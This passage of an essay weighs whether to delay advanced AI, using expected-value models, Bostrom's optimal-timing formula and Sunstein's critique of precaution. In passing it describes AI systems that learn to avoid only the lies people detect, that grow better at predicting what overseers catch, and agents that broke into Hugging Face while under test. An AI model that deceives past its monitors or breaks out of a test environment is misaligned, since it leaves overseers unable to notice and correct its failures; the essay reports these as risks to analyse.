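In the example of the company, everything depended on whether it would learn something by waiting, and much of the dispute about AI depends on the same question. People should go slowly and keep learning if they can learn from small failures how to prevent a large one, but this caution achieves much less if the small failures don't resemble the large one.

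Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error", in a passage that one of Yudkowsky's readers quotes. Another researcher, Sam Marks, thinks systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct the problem. Yudkowsky agrees that experiments teach something. Several readers concluded that the two sides disagree about how much of this learning would carry over to far more capable systems, and that Yudkowsky's post gives no way to measure this.

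The company's choice shows why the amount matters. Suppose that waiting allows it to run a test that catches a share $s$ of uncontrollable systems and never rejects a controllable one. If the company waits and deploys whatever passes, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times (1-s) \times 150 = 15s - 6$$

Irreversible deployment now is worth 4, so waiting is better only if the test catches more than two-thirds of uncontrollable systems. Waiting is worth 7.5 if the test catches 90% of them, but only 1.5 if it catches half, in which case deploying now is better for the company.

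A bad test is a reason to hurry here because the disaster costs only 150. If it cost 1,000, immediate deployment would be worth −81 and deploying after the 50% test would be worth −41, so the company should not deploy in either period. Among people who doubt that small failures teach much, those who expect a moderate disaster therefore have little reason to wait, while those who expect an enormous one have reason to want a ban.

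Some developers are betting that they can learn from failures. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that, even if nobody can guarantee that a model is aligned, developers can build enough safeguards to catch and fix a misaligned one. This strategy works only if people notice the failures while they can still correct them.

The incidents of 2026 have given developers many small failures to learn from, but Carlsmith gives three reasons why such warnings may not be enough. First, noticing a problem doesn't solve it. A developer who penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so incidents could become rarer even if the systems were no safer. Third, some developers may continue despite the warnings. Similarly, emissions are still a problem even though scientists first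 calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s.

Experience with small cases can also fail without any deception. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers were experts with a good theory, but they expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a more useful way to compare such cases, by asking whether a system goes off course faster than people can correct it. Mars Observer drifted towards disaster for 11 months without any sensor revealing it. France noticed the attack but responded too slowly. Experiments could partly address the disagreement in these terms, because developers can measure how long their staff take to notice a fault and stop an agent, though they can't yet measure how much faster a superintelligence would be.

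### Why proof is too much to ask

Even if people get only one attempt, they don't necessarily need a proof of safety. Nobody has such a proof for any leading model, and engineers can't give mathematical guarantees about space probes either. Yudkowsky himself says that people misrepresent him when they claim he demands a perfect mathematical theory in advance.

The company in the example doesn't need to be certain that the system is controllable to justify deploying it. If it deploys irreversibly now, its expected value is 20 − 160$p$, where $p$ is the chance that the system is uncontrollable, so deploying is better than never deploying if $p$ is below 12.5%. If a disaster caused a loss of 15,000 instead of 150, $p$ would have to be below about 0.13%. The company needs stronger evidence of controllability as the possible loss grows, but it would need certainty only if the loss were infinite.

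Strong evidence may still be very hard to get. To be 95% confident that failures happen less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, and whether they do is the point in dispute. A less demanding conclusion is therefore more defensible: developers should have evidence in proportion to what they could lose, but they also have to consider what they lose while collecting it.

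### The costs of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that not building superintelligence is also deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares the decision to build it to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

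His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, or 1,400 if they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

where $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone. On this measure, launching is worthwhile at any risk below about 97%. That is a good reason to doubt the measure. As Bostrom says, few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life should double or end at once. His later models give less weight to very long lives, and they recommend waiting longer.

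He also lets people choose when to launch. Let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe today and $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is $m_0$ before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ after a successful one (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the waiting times it produces.

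| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If safety research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even with a 50% risk of killing everyone. The same reasoning applied to the company that learned nothing by waiting. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come at speeds in between, where waiting longer keeps reducing the risk.

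The model seems to overstate the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, so that the average person has 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. During a pause of a few years, perhaps a third as many people would die as the model assumes.

A bigger limitation is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In a note published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk but left this for later. His 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered that risk and future generations counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), another timing model, found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept, and that selfish people should accept even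 more. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than the 97% suggests. He would move quickly until the first such system exists, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn most from testing the real thing. He would shorten the pause if the system keeps passing its tests and extend it if it fails. The pause again has quasi-option value, which depends on decision-makers being willing to act on bad results. It also depends on the system staying under control during testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were being tested.

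### Rivals, and precaution that cuts both ways

A company that waits may also lose its lead. Suppose a rival will deploy a system with the same possible flaw whatever the company does, and that everyone would lose 150 in a disaster. If the company waits, it gives up 10 in the first period and still faces the same risk of disaster, so its expected value is 9 − 15, or −6. If it deploys now, its expected value is 4. Waiting makes sense only if the rival waits too, or if the company can use the time to protect itself.

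Bostrom lists other ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. Governments might build powerful surveillance systems to enforce the pause. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, and humanity would then lose whatever superintelligence could have offered. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly argued that a worldwide ban would be a one-shot problem too.

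The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this kind of objection to precaution in general, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule that forbids any action that might cause serious harm also forbids inaction, because doing nothing has dangers too. People often miss this because they look at only one of the dangers. Applied to AI, a rule against risking irreversible harm would prohibit both releasing a system that might escape and delaying one that might cure cancer, since the patients who died in the meantime could not be brought back.

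Sunstein still thinks irreversibility matters, and that it is often worth making sacrifices to keep options open, as long as people count what they might lose on both sides. By a rough estimate, even if superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, delaying it by a year would save more of the people alive today than it would lose if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a year of safety research would achieve that.

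Although the deaths during a delay are irreversible, a government that pauses AI development this year can resume it next year. It would have no such choice after releasing a system that nobody can stop. This is a good reason to prefer delay when the risks look similar, though it is weaker if a pause would be hard to end or would give the lead to a less careful rival.
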